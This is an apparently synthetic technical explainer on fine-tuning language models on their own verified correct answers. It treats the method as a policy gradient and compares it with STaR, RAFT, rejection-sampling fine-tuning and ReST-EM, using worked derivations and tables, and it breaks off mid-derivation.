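# Fine-tuning a language model on its own correct answers as a policy gradient: how it relates to PPO, GRPO and DPO, and how to audit the reward

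## How a model is trained on its own correct answers

Filtered fine-tuning trains a language model on text it has written itself. A developer gives the model a problem, samples several answers, checks them with a program and trains the model only on those that pass. The cycle then repeats with the improved model. The method suits problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with known results or coding tasks that come with tests.

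Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, or filtered fine-tuning, goes by many names. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls it success conditioning and finds the same idea in tool-use training and robotics. For language models, he counts it among the core components of post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a usable one, and notes that DeepSeek used it to stabilise the reinforcement learning of its reasoning model R1. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning on instructions, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Filtered fine-tuning does not fit neatly into one of these categories, because it applies the loss function of supervised fine-tuning to data selected by the kind of check that reinforcement learning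 with verifiable rewards depends on.

### Probability, loss and gradient

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw picks the next one. The probability of a complete response y with T tokens is the product of these token probabilities:

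π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

In reinforcement learning, such a distribution over actions is called a policy, and π denotes the model viewed as a policy. A whole response can have a tiny probability even when each of its tokens is likely. If the model gives each token in a 200-token response a probability of 0.95, the whole response has a probability of about one in 28,500. Training therefore uses logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum.

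The supervised loss on a set D of prompts and responses is

L = −Σ log π(y|x), summed over the pairs (x, y) in D,

and it is small when the model finds the responses in D probable. Training lowers it by moving the parameters a little way against its gradient. What this does to a single token is easy to work out. The network first computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A step on the loss pushes the score of the token that actually stands in the response up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and pushes the score of every other token down in proportion to that token's own probability. A token with p = 0.2 therefore gets an upward push of 0.8, and one with p = 0.99 a push of only 0.01. Most of the force lands on places where the model could easily have written something else. (The scores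 are not free to move separately, since one set of parameters produces all of them, so a step on one response also shifts the probabilities of others.)

This loss does not depend on where y came from. Davis and Recht (2025) remark in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the outputs.

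### One round on one problem

In one example problem, a teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 30, and the model must find how many are left. It produces eight responses, and a verifier compares each final answer with the stored solution, 54.

| Response | Working | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 12 = 84, 84 − 30 = 54 | 54 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 × 12 = 84 | 84 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 × 12 = 84, 84 + 30 = 114 | 114 | 0 |
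| 4 | 70 + 14 = 84, 84 − 30 = 54 | 54 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 × 12 = 82, 82 − 30 = 52 | 52 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 + 12 = 19, 30 − 19 = 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 × 12 = 74, 74 − 30 = 54 | 54 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 × 12 = 84, 84 − 30 = 64 | 64 | 0 |

The training program keeps responses 1, 4 and 7, pairs each with the problem and takes a supervised step on the three pairs. It does the same for thousands of other problems, and then the model generates new responses. Response 7 reaches the correct answer only because two mistakes cancel out. A verifier that checks only the final number accepts both it and response 1, so the model is trained on both.

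The reward r(x, y) is the verifier's mark as a number, here 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The pass rate is the probability that a response to a given prompt earns the mark:

ρ(x) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y), summed over all possible responses y.

Nobody can carry out that sum, so one estimates it from samples. Three acceptances in eight give an estimate of 0.375, with a standard error of about 0.17, which is a reminder of how little eight responses reveal about one problem. Averaging over the prompts in the training set gives the expected reward,

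J = E[ρ(x)],

which with rewards of 0 and 1 is simply the share of responses the verifier accepts. Reinforcement learning tries to raise this number.

When the pass rate ρ is low, the procedure has few correct answers to train on. At ρ = 0.01, a batch of eight responses contains an accepted one only about 8% of the time, and at ρ = 0 no batch ever does. As Davis and Recht put it, the base model must already do non-trivially well before fine-tuning on correct answers can help, and no refinement of the policy gradient removes this requirement.

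### REINFORCE, baselines and advantages

The policy gradient ∇J is the direction in parameter space in which expected reward rises fastest. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates it from n sampled responses:

∇J ≈ (1/n) Σ rᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|x)

To compute the policy gradient, we take the direction that would make each response more probable, multiply it by the reward that response earned, and average over the responses. On the pencil problem, the five wrong responses contribute nothing because their reward is zero, so the result is very similar to the supervised update on responses 1, 4 and 7.

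The estimate is right on average and noisy in any one batch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats this as the central difficulty of policy gradients: one can write the gradient down easily but can hardly estimate it with low variance. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b(x), an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt. What is left is the advantage,

Aᵢ = rᵢ − b(x),

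which measures how much better a response did than the model usually does on the same prompt. With the batch average of 0.375 as baseline, the three accepted pencil responses get a weight of 0.625 and the five rejected ones −0.375. The rejected responses now take part, and the update makes them less probable.

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the response being scored. The probabilities of all responses sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the model's own responses is zero, and multiplying it by b still gives zero. The batch average does not quite meet this condition, because it includes each response's own reward. With eight responses, the expected step keeps its direction but shrinks to seven eighths of its size. Subtracting a baseline is useful because it reduces the variance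 of the gradient estimate. Suppose seven of eight responses are correct. Plain REINFORCE pushes up the probability of all seven, and these pushes largely compete with one another because the probabilities must sum to one. With a baseline of 7/8, each correct response gets a weight of 1/8 and the incorrect one gets −7/8.

The choice of reward values also matters. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses −1 for a wrong response and 1 for a correct one, instead of 0 and 1. This is equivalent to subtracting a baseline of one half from the 0/1 reward and doubling the result, so a wrong response has a negative weight even in the paper's plain REINFORCE.

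Russo defines the advantage separately for each token, as the chance of eventual success after writing the token minus the chance before writing it. In the pencil problem, after "7 × 12 = 84, 84", a minus sign has a positive advantage and a plus sign has a strongly negative one. The response-level advantage gives every token in the response the same number, whether the token is good or bad.

### Where the responses come from, and how far the model moves

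Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current model, y ~ π(·|x), and off-policy when they come from an earlier or different one, y ~ π_old(·|x). Xiong and colleagues point out that strict on-policy training has to collect new responses after every gradient step, because one step already changes the model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, use a parameter S for the number of gradient steps between one sampling of responses and the next. Their algorithm is ordinary REINFORCE at S = 1, and at larger S most of the steps use responses from an earlier model.

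The usual measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, a frozen copy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], summed over all responses y.

The KL divergence averages, over responses sampled from the current model, the natural logarithm of the current model's probability for the response divided by the reference model's. For example, if a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the current model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two models in the formula changes it to 0.51.

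Pass@k is a measure for evaluation, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled responses solves. For independent samples its expected value is

pass@k = E[1 − (1 − ρ(x))ᵏ].

Pass@1 equals the expected reward if the same verifier marks the answers, but pass@k with a larger k can distinguish models that have the same pass@1. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but the first has a pass@8 of 0.996 and the second has a pass@8 of 0.5. Training that makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve may raise its pass@1 without changing its pass@8.

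### From STaR to Llama 2

Learning only from successes predates today's models. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) compared training a question-answering system to imitate only its correct answers with training it by REINFORCE with a baseline, which also uses its incorrect answers.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied imitation of successes to step-by-step reasoning. They showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, about ten worked examples and had it write one response per problem by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. They kept the responses with the correct final answer. Where the model failed, they added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. If the new response reached that answer, they kept it and deleted the hint, so the training data looked as though the model had solved the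 problem without help. In each round, they restarted from the original pre-trained model to avoid overfitting, fine-tuned it on the whole collection, and used the resulting model to write the next collection.

The hint was meant to address the starvation problem, and it helped more on some tests than others. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned on answers without reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, hints raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. This produced worse models, because they were trained on more correct answers that had been reached by wrong reasoning.

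*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) replaces the answer key with a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to score responses. For each prompt, Dong and colleagues drew K responses from the current model, between 8 and 32 in most runs, kept the one with the highest score and fine-tuned the current model on it, without going back to the original model. Because the method ranks responses instead of applying a pass mark, the best of eight bad responses still goes into the training set. They could also subtract a KL penalty from the score before ranking. For this penalty, they chose the order of the two models given above because it discourages the trained model from writing what the initial model would hardly ever have written. They call their method off-policy because sampling and training are separate, and even another model may supply the responses. In the basic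 form, though, each round begins with fresh responses from the current model, and only the later training steps in that round are off-policy.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* and ran it as a single round. They first fine-tuned a model on the human-written solutions of GSM8K, then drew 100 responses per problem from it at temperature 0.7. They discarded wrong answers and any response whose arithmetic failed a check in Python, which would have caught response 7 above. From the rest they kept one response for each distinct list of equations, added the human solutions and fine-tuned the pre-trained model on the combined set. The accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-7B rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. On average, 53.3 of its 100 responses per problem were correct, but only 5.25 of those were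 distinct. The 33-billion-parameter model averaged 88.7 correct responses but only 2.78 distinct ones, and its accuracy did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain to the number of different correct solutions and conclude that near-identical ones add little.

Meta used the best-of-K version for its Llama 2 chat models in the same year. It sampled K responses per prompt from the most recent 70-billion-parameter chat model, kept the one that a reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on the responses it kept. Each new version started again from the base model. The smaller chat models trained on the large model's responses, so their training was off-policy from the first step. At first each version learned only from its predecessor's responses, and the third became worse at some things, such as writing rhymes. Meta then added the best responses from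 all earlier versions. Up to the fourth version this was the only reinforcement learning Meta used, but later it also ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), the field's standard algorithm, on the resulting model.

Wang and colleagues place STaR, RAFT, ReST-EM and Llama 2's rejection sampling in one family, and Zelikman and colleagues had described STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient. If that is right, the checker is a reward function, and filtering the responses, which looks like data cleaning, determines what the model optimises. PPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are then alternative ways to use the same eight pencil responses. The remaining questions are which of them makes the best use of the five failures and how far to trust a verifier that accepted response 7.

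## Why training on correct answers follows the policy gradient

The claim that filtering turns a checker into a reward rests on a derivative that takes only a few lines. Take a single prompt x. A frozen copy of the model, π₀, writes the responses, and the verifier accepts a share ρ(x) of them. By Bayes' rule, response y makes up a share π₀(y|x) r(x, y) / ρ(x) of the accepted ones. Rejected responses drop out because r = 0, and dividing by ρ(x) makes the remaining shares add up to one. For a model with parameters θ, the average supervised loss on the accepted responses is therefore

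ℓ(θ) = −(1/ρ(x)) Σ π₀(y|x) r(x, y) log π_θ(y|x), summed over all responses y.

Only the logarithm depends on θ. The frozen copy fixes everything in front of it, including ρ(x), so the direction that lowers the loss fastest is

−∇ℓ(θ) = (1/ρ(x)) Σ π₀(y|x) r(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y|x).

The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, ∇ log π_θ = ∇π_θ / π_θ. Before the first training step the model is still identical to its frozen copy, so π₀ cancels the π_θ in the denominator:

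−∇ℓ(θ) = (1/ρ(x)) Σ r(x, y) ∇π_θ(y|x) = (1/ρ(x)) ∇ρ(x).

The last equality holds because ρ(x) is the sum of π_θ(y|x) r(x, y) over responses y, and the verifier's marks r(x, y) do not depend on θ. So the supervised step on accepted responses points in the same direction as the gradient of the pass rate and differs only by a factor of 1/ρ(x). Russo proves this as a lemma for a distribution of prompts, and concludes that REINFORCE is the special case of filtered fine-tuning in which the model generates new responses after every step.

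The two directions agree in every finite batch too. In the pencil problem, both methods add up the log-probability gradients of responses 1, 4 and 7. REINFORCE divides the sum by eight and the supervised loss divides it by three, so the supervised step is 8/3 times as long. At a pass rate of 0.01 the ratio would be about 100, which matters to anyone who copies a learning rate from one method to the other. (It matters less with AdamW, the usual optimiser, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size and so cancels most of a constant factor.)

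The derivation holds whether or not the accepted answers are correct. The pass rate measures how often answers are accepted, and response 7 has the same weight in the parameter update as response 1.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. A and B are correct and have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, while C is wrong and has probability 0.7, so the pass rate ρ is 0.3. Each answer has its own adjustable score, or logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The derivative of the pass rate with respect to the logit of answer j is πⱼ(rⱼ − ρ), where πⱼ is the answer's probability and rⱼ is its reward, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. This gives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for A, 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for B and 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.21 for C.

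The negative gradient of the supervised loss with respect to each answer's logit is that answer's share of the training data minus its current probability. Two thirds of the accepted responses are A and one third are B.

| Answer | Mark | Probability | Share of accepted responses | Policy gradient | Filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.14 | 0.467 |
| B | correct | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.07 | 0.233 |
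| C | wrong | 0.7 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.700 |

In every row, the filtered gradient equals the policy gradient divided by 0.3. A step of size 1 along the policy gradient raises the pass rate from 0.30 to 0.37. The same step along the filtered gradient raises it to 0.56, and a step of size 0.3 along the filtered gradient has exactly the same effect as the policy-gradient step.

C gets the largest push of the three, and it is downward, even though C never appears in the training data. This happens because of the softmax. Each time the model trains on A, A's logit rises by 0.8, while the logits of B and C fall by their own probabilities, 0.1 and 0.7. Training on B also lowers C's logit by 0.7.

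Training on A or B lowers the logit of C, but that alone would not make the model better, since training on C would lower A and B in the same way. Without a filter, C makes up 70% of the data. Each appearance of C raises its logit by 0.3 and each appearance of A or B lowers it by 0.7, so the average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. A model that trains on all of its own fresh responses therefore does not change on average. This is because the expected gradient of the log-probability is zero, the same fact that justifies baselines in policy gradient methods. Filtering out C removes the increases to its logit and keeps the decreases.

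A real network has no separate logit for each complete response. Response 2 in the pencil problem, which stops at 84, begins the same way as response 1, and training on response 1 makes that shared beginning more likely. A step on correct responses can therefore make a particular wrong response more likely. The identity implies only that a small enough step raises the total pass rate.

### Several prompts

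With more than one prompt, the factor 1/ρ(x) does more than rescale the gradient, because it differs from prompt to prompt. Whether the factor remains depends on how the training program averages.

Suppose a model answers two prompts eight times each, a hard one with a pass rate of 0.1 and an easy one with a pass rate of 0.9. On average, the verifier accepts 0.8 responses to the hard prompt and 7.2 to the easy one, so if all accepted responses are kept and weighted equally, the easy prompt has nine times as many in the data. But by the identity, the average accepted response contributes ∇ρ(x)/ρ(x), and the factor 1/ρ(x) is 10 for the hard prompt and about 1.11 for the easy one. Multiplying this factor by the number of accepted responses gives 8 for both prompts, so each contributes 8∇ρ(x) on average. Keeping every correct response with equal weight is therefore plain REINFORCE up to scale,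 and it follows the gradient of the average pass rate.

Many programs instead give every solved prompt the same weight, by averaging over its correct responses first or by keeping just one. The factor of 1/ρ then remains in each prompt's gradient, and it is 10 for the hard prompt and 1.11 for the easy one. Since ∇ρ/ρ = ∇ log ρ, the procedure does gradient ascent on the average log pass rate. Improving a prompt's pass rate from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the expected reward as much as improving it from 0.8 to 0.9, but the first adds 0.69 to the prompt's log pass rate and the second adds 0.12.

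Davis and Recht show that the logarithm is exact if the model keeps answering each prompt until it has a fixed number of correct responses. Nobody wants to wait that long on a very hard prompt. With a fixed number N of samples, some prompts end up with no correct response and contribute nothing, so the expected gradient is smaller than ∇ log ρ(x) by the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ, a factor that *ANCORA* (2026), a paper on training by self-play, also points out. The multiplier on ∇ρ(x) becomes

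w(ρ) = [1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ] / ρ.

With eight samples, this factor is 5.7 instead of 10 at a pass rate of 0.1, and 7.7 instead of 100 at a pass rate of 0.01. It can never exceed N, the number of samples. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the gradient of log ρ equals the infinite sum ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + …. Averaging over the successes among N samples gives an unbiased estimate of the first N terms, while plain REINFORCE estimates only the first. Drawing more samples therefore makes the REINFORCE estimate less noisy without changing its objective, whereas under equal weighting it moves the objective closer to the logarithm.

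A cap on the number of correct responses per prompt falls between the two. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) proves that any weighting based only on how many of the N responses succeeded multiplies ∇ρ(x), on average, by a function of the pass rate. The effects for the hard and the easy prompt are below, with eight samples each unless stated otherwise.

| What the program keeps | Responses kept, hard prompt | Responses kept, easy prompt | Weight on hard prompt's ∇ρ relative to easy |
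|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct response | 0.80 | 7.20 | 1.0 |
| At most four, chosen at random | 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.8 |
| One per solved prompt, chosen at random | 0.57 | 1.00 | 5.1 |
| One per prompt, sampling until success | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.0 |

Limiting each problem to four solutions during data cleaning nearly doubles the relative weight of hard problems. Choosing those four at random also matters, because keeping the four shortest would in effect reward brevity.

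Researchers disagree about whether the logarithm is a better objective than the plain pass rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats the logarithm as the principled choice because ordinary classifiers maximise the log-probability of the right label, and it argues that researchers maximise the pass rate only because they cannot differentiate through sampling. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling of the pass rate to the pass rate itself, and object that the logarithm is a true likelihood only when a prompt has a single correct answer. Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as an answer. Thousands of responses to a school word problem reach 54, but the final number is unique, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* defines the likelihood over final answers, treating the reasoning as a hidden intermediate step. The objection is stronger for programming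 tasks, where many different programs are correct. Davis and Recht also note that a model flexible enough to solve every prompt reaches the same optimum under either objective, so the choice affects the path of training more than the ideal end result.

Zheng adds a practical worry about noise. Under equal weighting, a prompt with one success in eight contributes as much as a prompt with eight, but its direction comes from a single response. Zheng therefore proposes a dial, a multiplier of ρ^(−γ). At γ = 0 it gives the plain pass rate and at γ = 1 the logarithm, and at γ = 0.5 the two prompts have multipliers of 3.2 and 1.05. The best setting depends on the evaluation metric and on the noise, so closeness to maximum likelihood is no guide by itself. The argument is mathematical, with a stylised example rather than a training run, but it makes the weighting of prompts a choice to be justified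 and not a by-product of how someone wrote the averaging code. (GRPO, which divides by the spread of the rewards, makes yet another choice.)

### What breaks the identity

The derivation applies to one specific loss and objective, and common shortcuts change the loss. The next table shows the average supervised gradient on the logits of the same three answers for four ways of building the training set. Only the first row is proportional to the policy gradient.

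| Training data | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted samples, temperature 1 | 0.467 | 0.233 | −0.700 |
| All accepted samples, temperature 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.100 | −0.700 |
| Accepted samples without duplicates | 0.300 | 0.400 | −0.700 |
| A teacher's answer, B | −0.200 | 0.900 | −0.700 |

π₀ cancels against π_θ only when the samples come from the current model, the one being updated. This condition fails from the second step on the same batch, and it fails from the start for responses written by a human or another model. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the case where the training text is a fixed reference solution. The supervised gradient is then still a policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference exactly, but it has an extra weight of 1/π(y|x). A solution with a probability of 0.01 under the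 model therefore gets a hundred times the weight it would have under REINFORCE.

This can make the model worse at the task even when the teacher's answer is correct. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 to two correct answers, A and B, and 0.05 to a wrong answer, C. A training step on B lowers the logits of A and C in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.9 times the step size for A and only 0.05 times the step size for C. With a step size of 0.5, the pass rate falls from 95% to 93%.

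As a remedy, Wu and colleagues multiply the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 100,000 problems with worked solutions. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 31.6% with the correction. This supports their diagnosis only loosely, because the per-token method is not the exact correction. The exact correction would use the probability of the whole response, which is numerically unstable. The per-token method maximizes the sum of the token probabilities, whereas the policy gradient maximizes their product.

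Sampling at a temperature other than 1 also breaks the identity, and this is easier to overlook. Temperature τ raises every token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 0.5 this squares them, so A's lead over B among the accepted responses grows from 2:1 to 4:1, and the training step favours A more than the policy gradient would. Greedy decoding, which the original STaR used, is the extreme case. It would produce C every time, and the verifier would reject it, leaving nothing to train on. Computing the loss at the same temperature as the samples restores the identity, for the pass rate at that temperature.

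Removing duplicates has the opposite effect. It gives A and B equal weight even though the model writes A twice as often, so the rarer answer counts for more than it would in the policy gradient. With N samples, a response appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π(y|x))ᴺ, so its weight relative to the policy gradient is [1 − (1 − π)ᴺ]/π, up to scale. This is the formula for equally weighted prompts, applied to single responses. Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so in practice this matters when a program treats similar responses as duplicates, as Yuan and colleagues did when they kept one response per distinct list of equations. Their method therefore optimises something other than the pass rate. In the example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, a step on the de-duplicated data also lowers the pass rate slightly.

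Like a teacher's answers, answers produced with a hint break the identity because they aren't sampled from the policy being trained. When STaR shows the model the answer and then deletes this hint from the training data, the response is sampled from π(y|x, hint), but the loss is computed on π(y|x). If a line of reasoning has a probability of one half with the hint and one in 10,000 without it, it appears in the training data 5,000 times as often as it would if the model sampled without the hint. Hints are meant to cause this distortion on problems the model never solves unaided, because the policy gradient estimated from unaided samples would be zero.

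The last condition for the identity is that the loss is summed over tokens. Some training code instead divides each response's loss by its length in tokens, T, as does the form of GRPO's objective in *SRFT* (Fu, Chen et al., 2025). Each token in a correct response of 100 tokens then has four times the weight of a token in a correct response of 400. The result is still a policy gradient, but for a reward of 1/T instead of 1, so training favors short correct answers. Dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch is harmless by comparison, because all responses in the batch have the same divisor.

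### Think, Prune, Train

Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, tested repeated filtered fine-tuning in an unusually simple form, with no hints, reward model or stronger teacher in the main runs. In each round, the current model wrote ten solutions to every training problem at temperature 0.8. They discarded the wrong solutions, kept one correct solution per problem, and fine-tuned the current model for one pass on a random sample of these (2,000 for GSM8K). Each round replaced all of the previous round's data, so a growing dataset could not explain the improvement. They evaluated the model on 500 test questions and required an exact match with the stored answer, including its format.

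| Model | Stage | Pass@1 | Pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | before training | 41.9% | 76.0% |
| | round 1 | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| | round 2 | 56.0% | 83.0% |
| | round 3 | 56.9% | 83.2% |
| | round 4 | 57.6% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | before training | 66.4% | 88.4% |
| | round 1 | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| | round 2 | 82.3% | 89.4% |
| | round 3 | 82.4% | 90.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and pass@20 hardly changed after that. Llama models also improved after one round. The 1-billion-parameter model went from 18.2% to 20.8%, and the 70-billion-parameter model, using 6,000 examples, went from 78.6% to 91.5%. (The paper is inconsistent about which 70-billion-parameter model it used, and gives the starting score as 76% in one place and 78% in others.) On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the smaller Gemma model rose only from 0.90% to 1.14% after four rounds,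 as one would expect when a model produces almost no correct answers to keep.

Gemma-2-2B reached 52.5% after training on its own correct responses, compared with 45.1% after training on 2,000 of its own responses without the correctness filter and 45.5% after training on 2,000 human-written solutions. Correctness alone does not explain the advantage over the human solutions, since those were presumably correct too. One possible explanation is that supervised training puts extra weight on text to which the model assigns low probability.

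The unfiltered run is harder to explain, because pass@1 rose by 3.2 points even though training on a model's own fresh responses should not change it on average. The sampling temperature may be the reason. Sampling at 0.8 favours answers that were already likely, and training on those samples makes them more likely still, which helps when the most likely answer is right. That would also fit the fall in pass@20 from 76.0% to 71.6%. But with 500 questions, the standard error of a score near 45% can be as much as 2.2 points, so part of the rise could be chance. The evaluation also required an exact format, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model improved at arithmetic or at formatting.

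The method is related to the policy gradient but doesn't meet the conditions above, because it samples at a temperature below 1 and takes many training steps on each round's responses. Keeping one response per question also moves the objective towards the logarithm of the pass rate. With ten samples per question, the gradient of the pass rate is multiplied by 6.5 when the pass rate is 0.1 and by 1.11 when it is 0.9.

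Costello and colleagues derive the link to reinforcement learning differently, but their argument does not hold as stated. They assign a reward of +1 to a correct response and −1 to a wrong one. Since mistakes in mathematics are often confined to a single step, they compare a correct and a wrong response that differ in one token, and assume that the two gradients at that token are equal in size and opposite in sign. Subtracting the wrong response's gradient from the correct one's would then give exactly twice the correct one's gradient, so leaving out the wrong response would only halve the result.

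A two-token vocabulary is enough to test the claim that the difference between the correct and wrong tokens' gradients is twice the correct token's gradient. Let the correct token have probability p and the wrong one 1 − p, and take gradients with respect to the correct token's logit. The gradient of log p is 1 − p and that of log(1 − p) is −p, so their difference is always 1. The claimed value, 2(1 − p), equals 1 only when p is one half. It is 0.2 at p = 0.9 and 1.8 at p = 0.1. With a larger vocabulary, the direction is wrong too, because the true difference raises the correct token's logit, lowers the wrong one's and leaves the rest unchanged, while twice the correct gradient lowers every other logit.

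The factor of 2 is nevertheless right on average, and no assumption about localised mistakes is necessary. A reward of +1 or −1 is 2r − 1, where r is the usual 0 or 1, so the expected gradient is

E[(2r − 1) ∇ log π] = 2 E[r ∇ log π] − E[∇ log π] = 2∇ρ,

because the second term is zero. Costello and colleagues looked for the equality in single pairs, and it exists only between totals. In the example with two tokens, a correct response pushes with strength 1 − p and occurs with frequency p, while a wrong one pushes with strength p and occurs with frequency 1 − p. Both products are p(1 − p). The example with three answers behaves in the same way, with the correct answers and the wrong one each contributing (0.14, 0.07, −0.21).

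So when the responses are freshly sampled from the current model, successes and failures give two estimates of the same direction on average, and using the failures can change only the noise. With only two possible answers and a pass rate of 0.1, the estimate from failures has 1/81 of the variance of the estimate from successes. At a pass rate of 0.9, it has 81 times the variance. Real prompts allow countless wrong responses, and making one less likely gives little indication of which response should replace it, so the benefit of using failures on hard prompts will usually be much smaller than in the two-answer case.

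## What changes when the same answers are used for many steps

Sampling and checking new responses often takes far more compute than another training step on existing ones, so a training program usually takes hundreds of steps on one batch before it samples again. Only the first step follows the policy gradient. After that, the model differs from the frozen copy that generated the responses, so later steps optimize a different objective.

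### A fixed target

The frozen copy π₀ fixes the training data, so the loss has the same minimum throughout the round. The model reaches it when its distribution over responses equals

π₊(y|x) = π₀(y|x) r(x, y) / ρ₀(x),

where ρ₀(x) is the frozen copy's pass rate. This is the distribution of the accepted responses, or the old policy conditioned on success. At any other point the loss exceeds its minimum by KL(π₊ ‖ π_θ), so each step on the batch is a step towards the same target. Russo also writes the target token by token. The new probability of a token is its old probability times the chance of success after writing it, divided by the chance of success before.

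In the example with three answers, where A and B are correct and C is wrong, the target is (2/3, 1/3, 0). Steps of size 1 on a fixed batch raise the pass rate from 0.30 to 0.56, then 0.72, then 0.79. The second step already differs from the policy gradient. It raises A's logit 1.5 times as much as B's, while the gradient of the updated model's own pass rate would raise it 2.5 times as much. The policy gradient raises each correct answer's logit in proportion to the answer's current probability, so A's lead over B keeps growing. With fresh samples after every small step, A would be about 14 times as likely as B by the time the pass rate reached 99%. Training on the fixed batch ends with A twice as likely as B, as it was at the start. At least when every answer has its own logit, reusing a batch therefore preserves the variety of correct answers better than REINFORCE does.

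Russo objects to calling such responses stale, because the target depends only on the frozen copy and they are exactly the right samples for it. They are stale only as samples for the current model's gradient.

### ReST-EM

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, arrive at the same target through expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting models with unobserved parts. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so for any distribution q over accepted responses

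log ρ_θ(x) ≥ Σ q(y) log [π_θ(y|x) / q(y)] = −KL(q ‖ π_θ).

EM raises the right-hand side in two alternating steps. The expectation step holds the model fixed and chooses the best q, which is π₊, making the two sides equal. The maximisation step holds q fixed and trains the model to reduce the divergence, which is supervised fine-tuning on the accepted responses. The inequality also implies a pass rate of at least e^(−KL). For example, a model whose divergence from the target is 0.1 on a given prompt passes at least 90% of the time on that prompt.

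Their procedure, ReST-EM, runs as follows.

1. Sample 32 responses to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, or 64 to each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS, at temperature 0.7 and choosing only among the 40 likeliest tokens.
2. Mark each response with the stored answer or the test cases, and keep at most ten correct responses per problem.
3. Fine-tune the original pre-trained model on them until the reward on a validation set stops improving.
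4. Sample the next round's responses from the resulting model.

Step 3 makes sense only under the fixed-target reading. A policy-gradient step has to start from the model that wrote the responses, whereas a fit to a fixed target can start anywhere. Singh and colleagues restart from the pre-trained model to limit drift. When they continued from the latest model instead, accuracy on APPS was about the same, but accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training data, was clearly lower. (The low temperature and the cap of ten mean that the target is not exactly π₊.)

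On MATH, a smaller PaLM 2 model gained 5.9 percentage points and the largest gained 6.3. On APPS, they gained 5.6 and 6.4. Singh and colleagues also tried STaR's hints in preliminary runs but dropped them, because the hints produced many more responses that reached a correct answer through wrong reasoning.

### How far one round moves the model

EM guarantees that the target is no worse than the old policy. Russo's main theorem gives the size of the improvement. He proves that π₊ solves a trust-region problem, which means maximising the gain while limiting how far the policy may move. The measure of movement is the chi-squared divergence,

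χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(a) [π(a)/π₀(a) − 1]².

For a single choice among actions, a short calculation shows why. Let Q(a) be the chance that action a succeeds, with average ρ₀ under the old policy. The gain from switching to another policy π is

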